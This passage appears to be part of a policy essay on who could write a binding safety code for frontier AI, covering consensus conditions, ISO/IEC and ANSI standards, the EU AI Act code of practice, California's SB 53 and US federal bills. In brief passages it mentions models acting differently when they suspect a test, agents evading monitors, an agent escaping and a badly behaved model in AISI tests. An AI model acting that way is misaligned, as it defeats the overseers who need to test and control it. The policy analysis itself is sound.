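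Later outside audits support the second explanation. More than three years after the survey, METR has employee-like access at Anthropic, while Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about OpenAI's unreleased models. Both arrangements fit the survey item that 98% of the experts endorsed. The survey shows that the writers of a code would have had a good list of topics in 2023 but would still have had to write most of the text.

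### Consensus as a condition for going ahead

Another proposal would make scientific agreement a condition for building the most dangerous systems. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that on 22 October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised the full statement, which also required strong public support.

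The signatories did not define the consensus, and two of the most prominent seem to have had different standards in mind. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes both. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wanted scientists to learn to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone tries to misuse them. Taken literally, Bengio's standard is one that almost no useful technology would meet, whereas a developer could meet Russell's by making the risk low enough.

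The policy analyst Dean Ball made a related objection, which Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball thought that any version of the policy specific enough to put into practice "would not feel nice to sign". He is probably right that the statement would lose many signatures if it named a regulator, a test and a penalty. That makes it a poor draft of a law, but it doesn't show that the condition is unreasonable.

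The 1977 workshop on K-12 suggests a workable condition. The experts there agreed only on a narrow claim about one organism, not that genetic engineering was safe. NIH then spent eighteen months on proposals, comments and hearings before it changed the rules. For AI, the claim would have to specify a particular system, a way of training it and a level of risk. To illustrate with invented figures, the condition might be that 90 of 100 researchers with no financial interest in the result, after seeing all the evidence, judge the chance of losing control of that system to be below 1 in 10,000.

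This is seriously difficult because nobody can study a superintelligence before it is built, whereas biologists could study E. coli K-12 itself. Researchers would have to extrapolate from weaker systems. They would have good grounds for that only if their theory had correctly predicted how several generations of models would behave, including when the models did not suspect a test. No theory has such a record, so the condition would not be met today on any reasonable reading.

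### Deciding under ignorance

Opponents of codifying a method are right that nobody can write a list of steps that will make a highly capable AI system safe. The Asilomar scientists instead wrote a procedure for deciding what to do while they did not know how dangerous their work was. It specified how much protection laboratories should use for the time being and which experiments they should not run.

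The most important part of such a procedure is its rule for what to do when evidence is missing. Two codes could require the same tests and paperwork but differ on this rule. Suppose a developer can't tell how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching. One code might let the developer proceed unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, while the other might confine the model to a sealed test environment until the developer finds out.

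The procedure also needs a rule for when its limits can be relaxed. NIH loosened its guidelines after experts concluded that the main laboratory organism was harmless. Anthropic had no comparable finding when it dropped its commitment to pause, which it did partly because of its competitors. Competition may be a good reason for a company to change its policy, but it is not evidence that a model is safe. A code could allow weaker safeguards only in response to new evidence about the system or the safeguards.

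An official method could still give false assurance. A buyer or minister who sees that a company has followed it may not read the caveat that the method does not establish alignment. Printing that caveat on the certificate, with a list of what the assessors could not determine, would help. It would help more if the certificate permitted only specified uses and expired when the model changed, because readers would then find it harder to treat it as a general verdict.

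The right instruction under such a procedure could be not to build a system yet if it might defeat any containment. Scher and colleagues reach that conclusion and propose rules to implement it. They would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the computing threshold for the strictest category in the EU's AI Act, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They chose low limits because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they expect governments to revise the numbers. Their proposal would halt much of the work that other codes would regulate, but it is a written method that developers could follow and inspectors could check without anyone having solved alignment.

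## Could technical standards bodies write it?

An engineering society wrote the American boiler code, and similar private bodies still write a lot of technical safety guidance. O'Keefe and colleagues describe privately developed standards as one of the main sources of compulsory safety measures in the United States. For frontier AI, the obvious candidates are ISO and IEC, which run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. According to Roberts and Ziosi, 45 countries participate in the committee and 25 more observe.

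### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC don't choose their own subjects. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that they respond to proposals from their members, which are mostly national standards bodies. A typical standard then goes through these steps:

1. A member proposes the standard, and the committee's members vote for about 12 weeks on whether to begin. Several of them must also promise to supply experts.
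2. The experts write a working draft, which takes as long as it takes.
3. Countries comment on a committee draft, usually for at least eight weeks, and the experts respond.
4. All national members vote on the revised text for 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the text still needs technical changes, members vote once more, for eight weeks, before publication.

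Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Voting and commenting alone can take 40 weeks. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, although they can start sooner.

The voting rule also affects what a standard contains. If only the 45 participating countries voted, 12 objections would block a draft that the other 33 supported. Writers therefore have good reason to avoid anything that a dozen countries might strongly oppose, such as a firm limit on risk.

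The experts on the committees formally represent their countries, but many work for companies that pay for their time. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that well-paid people from big technology companies spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Each country has one vote, but a multinational company can place experts on several national committees and so influence several votes.

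ISO and IEC also earn money by selling their standards, as do national bodies. The German body, DIN (2026), charges at least €149.80 for a draft of a European AI standard. That is a small sum for a developer, but it is an obstacle for outsiders, who are supposed to be able to check the method.

### What gives a standard force

Companies adopt some standards without any pressure, because their products won't work together otherwise. At an AI summit in India in February, Etienne Chaponniere of the chip company Qualcomm said that a telecoms company can't ship a product that doesn't comply with the standards, whereas AI safety standards tend to come after the products. Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026) has a transcript of the discussion.

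A safety standard therefore needs outside support, such as a law that refers to it or a customer who requires it in a contract. A government department buying an AI service, for example, could accept bids only from certified suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi note that in some industries a few dominant buyers have forced their suppliers to change in this way. Customers for AI models come from every sector, so few of them have that much power over a developer.

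World Trade Organization rules give international standards further weight by encouraging countries to base technical regulations on them, with broad exceptions. American antitrust law also gives genuine standard-setting special protection. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that this protection makes standard-setting a less risky way for rival AI companies to work together on safety. That could matter a good deal for frontier AI, where some safeguards are expensive and no company wants to be the only one paying for them.

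### What a certificate covers

SC 42 has already published standards on managing AI. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside auditor can certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001, and OpenAI and Anthropic have obtained certificates.

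The auditor checks that the company has a process for assessing risks and follows it. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies with very different criteria can both pass. The certificate also covers the organisation rather than a particular model, so it does not show whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI had one by February 2026, about six months before it found that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

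Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that a certificate for an individual model might lose its value soon after a company received it, because language models change so often. Some therefore thought it better to certify organisations.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the companies' frontier safety frameworks with international risk management standards and looks for ways to combine their strengths. The standards have broad agreement behind them, but they contain little that is specific to frontier models. The particular dangers and thresholds are in the frameworks, and each company wrote its own.

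### Fifty interviews about standards

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed people with a wide range of views, including some who write standards, some who use them and some from competing organisations. They didn't want to rely only on the writers, who have an interest in their own institutions doing the work. One interviewee said that to some standards writers "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

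The interviewees generally agreed that the big standards bodies are well respected by governments and industry. They were less confident that anyone would use the standards these bodies produce. Companies were starting to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, but that was an exception. Industry groups and government institutes publish similar guidance faster, and many interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of documents to choose from.

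They also disagreed about whether technical committees should handle questions of value. The study's example is bias in language models. Under an American rule of thumb, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If an employer hired 50% of its male applicants and 38% of its female applicants, the ratio would be 76% and the process would fail. One interviewee said that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. Standards committees are supposed to settle disagreements on technical grounds, but no technical argument can settle this one or determine how much catastrophic risk a society should accept.

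Interviewees said that civil society groups, small firms and poorer countries took too little part, but that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further. Some newcomers could not attend regularly, and they reopened questions on which the committee had nearly agreed. ISO and IEC have faster procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi warn that these are still slow compared with AI development, and that the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process.

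Several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the standards committees, though this may have since changed. By February 2026 OpenAI had an AI standards lead, and Google DeepMind's Joslyn Barnhart said standards had become a top priority for her company, which had not invested heavily in them before.

Roberts and Ziosi concluded that the traditional bodies should handle well-established, "trailing-edge" issues and work with faster organisations that write detailed specifications for the "leading edge". They rejected replacing the traditional bodies altogether, as happened with the internet, where ISO's efforts largely failed and the Internet Engineering Task Force wrote the rules. Companies needed internet standards to connect their products, but they have weaker reasons to agree on strict safety rules without outside pressure. Roberts and Ziosi also rejected simply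 speeding up ISO, because haste would weaken the consensus that gives its standards their authority.

For the clause on monitoring internal agents, for example, a formal standard could require developers to log every command, have people who did not build the monitor test it with staged violations, and record each failure. These practices would probably still make sense in five years. A government AI institute could describe what a convincing staged violation looks like and update the description whenever agents learned new ways to evade monitoring. Neither the standards body nor the institute should decide whether a 1% miss rate is acceptable.

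This division of labour seems right for that clause. But most of the danger in frontier AI lies at the leading edge, so the faster organisations would write the clauses that matter most, and their procedures offer fewer guarantees that everyone affected will get a say.

### The case for standards at the frontier

Some people want formal standards to do more than record settled practice. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* quotes a 2019 report by Peter Cihon, who thought standards aimed at market efficiency and ethics might not be enough to encourage "use of safety specifications in fundamental research".

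A standard could steer research by requiring evidence that nobody can yet supply well. For example, it could require developers to report how much a model's behaviour changes when the model suspects it is being tested. This would give developers a reason to pay for better measurements and give researchers a goal. The standard wouldn't need to specify how to measure the change. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, argued at the February summit that standards for a company's process can last even as the evaluations used under them change with the models.

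The other hope is that technical agreement will make political agreement easier. *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (von Ingersleben-Seip, 2023) found that experts from rivals such as the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. *Global Standard-Setting for Artificial Intelligence* (Bello y Villarino, 2023) considers what such work might mean for international law, using the example of ISO/IEC 22989, a July 2022 standard that defines AI concepts and terms. Bello y Villarino describes it as the only international effort to have produced a text on AI with global character.

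Shared definitions would help negotiators, who could otherwise spend months debating what counts as a model or an incident. But two governments can agree on what a "training run" is and still disagree about which ones to forbid. Standards are more likely to make a treaty easier to write and check than to make governments want one.

### An American standard for frontier risks

In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited people to help write a standard specifically for frontier AI. The project, INCITS 594, is titled "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) states that the standard will cover the whole of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems, and gives cyber and biological threats as examples of the dangers.

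The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI has accredited, is running the project. Its AI committee is also the American delegation to SC 42, which would make it easier to propose the result as an international standard later. The committee's members have included technology companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as the tractor maker John Deere and the health company Kaiser Permanente, according to INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*. ANSI also invited government, universities and civil society to join the new work.

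The Frontier Model Forum has been prominent in the project from the start. Meserole endorsed it in ANSI's announcement and chaired a discussion of it in July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. He had said in February that the best practices frontier developers were converging on should "graduate" into formal standards. He also noted that some American states require a developer to have a safety framework without specifying what it must contain.

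ANSI's agenda for the July meeting, *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), called the framework "newly approved". That seems to mean INCITS had approved the project, because the June announcement described the standard as work still to be done and gave its date as "202x". According to ANSI's report on the meeting, *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), speakers discussed how to write a standard abstract enough to last and how to certify systems that keep changing. They also considered using capability thresholds and threat modelling in place of data that doesn't exist yet.

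The agenda described the framework as drawing on the risk management processes that leading developers have published. This should make it practical, since the developers know what they can do. But it could also have the same gaps as those processes, such as the lack of a clear risk tolerance. The success of INCITS 594 will depend on whether its outside participants can add requirements that no developer has adopted yet.

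### Europe's first standard under the AI Act

The European Commission asked two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act. Their joint committee missed its August 2025 deadline. Two months later, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an "exceptional and temporary" shortcut. If national members approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a final vote and deal with any comments in the next version.

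The first standard, EN 18286, sets requirements for a quality management system. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026. It took effect under the Act on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Even with the shortcut, the standard took roughly a year to go from the enquiry stage to legal effect. Within that year, Anthropic's safety policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4.

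The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, citing the late preparation of standards.

The delayed standards would not have governed frontier models anyway, because the European Commission requested them to support the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing. A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model will have to meet those requirements for the tool. The Commission has endorsed the separate code of practice for the model itself, which includes ten commitments on safety and security.

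EN 18286 also has much the same limitation as ISO/IEC 42001. It covers governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) advertises a way for companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 to map their existing management system onto the Act. A similar standard for frontier developers would make their paperwork easier to compare, but an inspector could not use it to determine whether a given model was too dangerous to release.

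The Commission can reject weak work, because it reviews each finished standard and decides whether following it should count as evidence of compliance. Hennessy's *European standardization in flux* argues that the EU has several robust ways to interfere in standard-setting but may damage the system's legitimacy by using them. A complaint to the European Ombudsman has questioned the transparency of the process and the range of experts on the committee.

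### Laws that defer to missing standards

In Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, Ignacio Cofone describes a circular result of these delays. A law requires AI systems to be accurate, robust or open to human oversight, and leaves standards bodies to define those words. When the standards don't arrive, each company has to decide what the law requires and document how it complied. If someone later sues, the court may have nothing else to consult, so it judges the company against a standard the company wrote.

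Cofone gives the example of a government agency that uses AI to look for fraud. No standard specifies how many innocent people the system may flag, so the agency or its supplier picks a figure. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm without any such external benchmark and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. Cofone argues that a published standard could have forced a correction sooner.

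Cofone blames underfunded standards bodies, and industry representatives on the committees who have reason to keep specifications loose. Both problems are worse because engineers think about how systems fail, lawyers think about responsibility and people's rights, and few people know both fields well. The AI Act, for example, requires both human oversight and accuracy, but doesn't say what to do if the most accurate system is one that people can't effectively oversee. He wants engineers and lawyers to draft such provisions together instead of reviewing each other's work afterwards.

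His examples come from hiring, benefits and policing, but the process is more circular for frontier AI. Barnhart, who works on standards at Google DeepMind, acknowledged in February that regulators had "made reference to standards that do not yet exist". A state law may require a safety framework without saying what it must contain. Developers write their own frameworks, and a committee then draws on them to write the standard that could specify what the law left out.

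Cofone proposes that a rule works if a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. ISO/IEC 42001 largely fails this test on acceptable risk. INCITS 594 could pass it by setting a minimum for each important decision, even if it took most of its wording from the developers.

### Which countries should take part

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three possible groups of countries. The first consists of the ten countries and the EU that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024. The ratings are the paper's own judgements:

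| Members | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Seoul signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All the countries in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for examining a model's internal workings |

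The paper would have the first group set safety thresholds because its members have similar values and attitudes to risk. That would make agreement easier, but the group with the least legitimacy would be making the most contentious decision. The arrangement would also leave out China, where DeepSeek is based. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was only months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks in July.

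Adding China would help with that, though the paper predicts that American suspicion of Chinese motives would be the main barrier, and that the talks would probably be held in private, mostly without companies, civil society or other countries. The two countries could sensibly start with incident response, since each would benefit from being warned if the other's AI agent escaped, and they could cooperate on this without limiting what they build.

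These options can be combined. A small group could write a standard quickly and later submit it to SC 42 for wider approval. The institutes can't vote there because each country has a single representative, usually its national standards body. They would have to advise that body or get one of their experts nominated.

The institutes already have a group of their own, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are close to the first row of the table, without Germany and Italy but with Kenya. The guidance it completed in July 2026 is for outside evaluators. AISI summarises its advice on four subjects:

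- defining what a test is meant to find out, and choosing benchmarks to match
- making results comparable, by paying attention to the settings used to run the model and the criteria used to score it
- repeatedly improving the effort to draw out a model's abilities
- keeping proper logs and fixing common faults

Individual members added their own advice. France's institute suggests that evaluators with little time first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. They can then start with light tests and do more thorough ones only if they find something. Canada's institute wants evaluators to disclose as much as possible about their methods while withholding material such as dangerous biological data. Singapore's discusses how to test a complete AI system, rather than just the model inside it, in realistic conditions.

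This is the kind of detailed, quickly revised guidance that Roberts and Ziosi thought should supplement formal standards. It would make two evaluators' results for the same model more comparable, which would help anyone trying to enforce a limit. None of the four subjects covers what result should stop a release. The network plans to work next on testing agents.

Roberts and Ziosi found only weak links between the institutes and the standards bodies. In the United States, NIST is trying to speed up standard-setting with "zero drafts", which it writes with public comment and offers to a standards body as a starting point. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the first, released in July, which offers templates for documenting datasets and models. NIST has also worked on a zero draft about testing, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF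 Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) responded to its early outline. A zero draft could save ISO's experts months of writing, but ISO's member countries would still need most of a year to comment and vote.

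## Could governments set it, alone or together?

If its legislature has given it the power, a government can make a developer hand over a model for testing and can block the model's release after a bad result. A standards committee can describe how to test a model, but it can't do either of these things.

### Powers that only a state has

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI. Better engineering would help to fill some of them, such as the lack of safety evidence before release, but at least five need public authority. Britain has no legal right of access to frontier models, no official limits on acceptable risk and no power to halt a deployment. The committee also considers Britain's liability rules and whistleblower protections inadequate.

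AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In 2024 another committee of MPs complained that the new AISI could not examine some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the first AI safety summit, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. Cooperation then improved, and Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 models. But the companies still choose what AISI sees. AISI is also not a regulator, so if its tests suggest that a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer can still release it.

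Liability law can give developers a financial reason to prevent harm, instead of ordering them to. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), objected that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. If a hospital buys an AI assistant under a contract that makes the hospital pay for any mistake, the developer has less financial reason to retrain the model, which the hospital can't do itself. A law could override such contracts. It could also let people sue without having a contract, such as the owner of a computer that an AI agent broke into.

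Whistleblowers matter because some of the worst failures may happen inside a company before any release. An employee who reports one may be breaking a confidentiality agreement, and if the company won't waive it, only the law can protect the employee. In October, former OpenAI and Anthropic staff told MPs why they had left over safety concerns, and the MPs then put that evidence to representatives of four AI companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

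British governments have been slow to take these powers. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes an earlier promise to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and to give AISI a basis in law. By April, Narayan was telling Parliament that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. That would still allow a law on frontier developers, but it isn't a commitment to pass one.

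The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee now recommends combining five approaches: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is a purely goal-based rule, so developers would depend on guidance or the courts to learn what it meant in practice.

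British law would also have limited reach. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could keep a model off the British market, but it couldn't stop a foreign company from training the model or using it internally.

### How Europe combined expert drafting with enforcement

The European Union could close a larger market to developers, and it has gone furthest in combining expert drafting with public enforcement. The AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable models, and the code of practice, which includes ten safety commitments, describes one way to meet them.

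To produce the code, the AI Office chose 13 independent experts to chair working groups. Around a thousand developers, academics, campaigners and others could comment on a series of drafts, starting in November 2024. The experts finished in July 2025, about two months after the date set in the Act. Companies had a reason to take part, because the Act would have let the Commission impose common rules if the experts had failed. Eight months from first draft to final text is quick by the standards of ISO or CEN and CENELEC, partly because the chairs could settle the wording themselves, without the votes of dozens of national delegations.

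About two dozen companies signed the code in the first weeks, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show some other way that it meets them.

The developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use them.

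Campaign groups complained during the drafting that the big developers had too much influence, partly because those developers had their own workshops with the chairs. The code's weakest point, that each developer chooses its own tiers of acceptable risk, is consistent with that complaint. But the drafters might have left the choice to developers anyway, because nobody could have told them what the right tiers were. The Commission could gradually close this gap by publishing its reasons whenever it accepts or rejects a developer's tiers. Other developers would then learn where the limit lies, much as people learn what "reasonable" means from decided cases.

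The Act also applies mainly to models placed on the European market. A model that a company uses only inside its offices in California is much harder for the Commission to regulate, even if the model's agents can do harm in Europe.

### Making companies keep their word

American states have left developers to write their own safety protocols. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to disclose their safety and security protocols and gives companies and the public a way to report major safety incidents to the state, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. The law targets "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or damage of $1 billion. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

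The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called it "trust but verify". Scott Singer led a guide to carrying it out, *Trust but Verify* (2026), for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The guide starts from the problem that legislators who act before they have good evidence may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for evidence leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose them, officials check what the companies say, and later laws can use what everyone has learned.

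*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went beyond transparency. It would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The law that New York eventually adopted is much closer to California's.

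However, a developer can comply by keeping a weak promise. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no American law yet requires a developer's precautions to be adequate for the risks. California can unintentionally discourage firm promises because it can fine developers for violating their own frameworks. A company that writes "we will pause" takes on a legal risk that a company writing "we may consider pausing" avoids.

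California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion. Bad publicity might still deter a company from breaking its framework in California, but a $1 million fine probably wouldn't.

California could fix part of this by specifying what a framework must contain. Singer and colleagues say the state still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover, and how to sort incident reports. They also think it needs a stronger system for evaluating models. So far, the state relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do.

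The usual objection to state laws is that they burden innovation. In his testimony to the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer warned Congress of a confusing and costly patchwork, with more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country. The White House shares this view. In March 2026 it asked for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would override state rules, after two earlier attempts to override them had failed (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus*).

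Thierer's number is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers because it counts AI bills on every subject. The frontier laws resemble one another, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus among the states on published safety frameworks. These laws apply to a handful of very large companies, most of which already had frameworks. Different deadlines for reporting the same incident are a nuisance, but a single federal form could fix that without weakening anyone's protection.

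### A licence without written terms

While the states were asking for documents, the federal government created a voluntary scheme for holding back models, through an executive order of June 2026. As the Federation of American Scientists describes it, national security agencies build a classified test of cyber ability. If a model exceeds a classified threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days' access. The model then goes first to "trusted partners", companies that run critical infrastructure and can use the time to find and repair their own weaknesses.

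The scheme has been less voluntary in practice than on paper. ARI reports that in June the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, and it calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. ARI's later blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, goes further, claiming that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

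ARI wants Congress to replace this arrangement, so it has a motive to describe it harshly. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) gives a similar account, in which a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

The arrangement's one merit is that it restrained powerful models when Congress had passed nothing. Its defect is that outsiders can't check officials' decisions. A developer doesn't know what to fix, and the public can't tell whether officials cleared a dangerous model or held one back because its maker had displeased them. The threshold may need to stay secret, since a published list of attack exercises would help attackers. But the government could publish the kinds of harm it considers, the steps it follows, the deadline for a decision and the reason for each refusal. The choice of trusted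 partners has no public criteria either, and the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish some.

The civilian body that might do this work, the Commerce Department's AI centre, is struggling. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) this autumn. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A director hired in April was fired within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

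Critics fear that politicians could now weaken or suppress the centre's findings. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. The story compares the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which publishes its results and then sets national standards. Publishing findings is an easy way to protect them from political pressure, because an official who wants to change one has to do it in view of people who can check it.

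The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. AISI shows that a government can hire people who design new tests, find the weaknesses in companies' monitors and publish the results, which weakens the common objection that governments lack the expertise to set a method. Britain lacks the legal powers to go with that expertise. The American government is exercising power, but it has barely funded its civilian testing centre, and the NSA's extensive knowledge of cyberattacks covers only one of the dangers.

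Governments, AI companies and policy groups also draw on the same few experts. Of those who worked on the Carnegie guide to SB 53, one writer has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. A government that wants independent experts will have to pay enough to keep them and limit how soon they can move to the companies they oversaw.

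### What Congress might do

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in who would do the work and what developers would have to obey.

| Proposal | Who would write binding safety standards | Who would test | What would bind the developer |
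|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Nobody | Independent verification organisations | An order blocking a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | The regulator, at least in effect, by granting or refusing approval | Independent verification organisations | A ban on releasing an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | The government | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Federal standards, emergency orders, civil penalties and liability for harm to others |

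As the table shows, the FRONTIER Act would let a regulator block a model without setting a binding standard. The regulator would then have to explain each decision from scratch, and developers would again have to guess what they needed to do to pass.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, mainly because it is the first to deal directly with AI that speeds up its own development. The federal centre could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to make a model, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Bounds on inputs look much easier to enforce, because an inspector can check them before training starts.

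The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Such cases could be hard to decide. If AISI's July tests had harmed someone, a court would have had to divide the blame between Anthropic, which built the worst-behaved model, and AISI, which gave it open internet access. Still, a developer that expected to pay part of the damages would have more reason to study how its models behave when others use them.

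*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could go further. The other two bills wouldn't override stronger state laws either. This is a change from June, when Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

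All three proposals could be too slow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee this summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would have until July 2028. Companies will probably have replaced their models several times by then. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once. That covers the worst cases, but the Secretary would be exercising the power for a year and a half before the standards existed.

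Companies can also shape the laws meant to restrain them. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's advice is still worth having, since few people know more about the subject, but relying on a company's draft is dangerous when a legislature has no experts of its own to tell which parts protect the public and which protect the company.

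### ARI's case for a federal floor

In September, ARI (2026) and a broad coalition, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking that government, rather than the companies, set binding standards. ARI's blueprint for doing this would cover only developers that have trained or started to train a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

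Each of these companies would keep writing its own framework, as in California, but a federal regulator would set minimum requirements for it. The framework would have to cover five dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each, the company would have to state how it tests, why those tests are enough, what result would make it act, and when it would tell the authorities. It would also have to say in advance when it would stop.

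Government examiners would then check separately whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. The first check is largely technical, and private verifiers might eventually share it. ARI would never let the government delegate the second, because that judgement determines how much risk the public bears. This distinction is useful, and it meets the main objection to SB 53 without discarding what the companies have already written.

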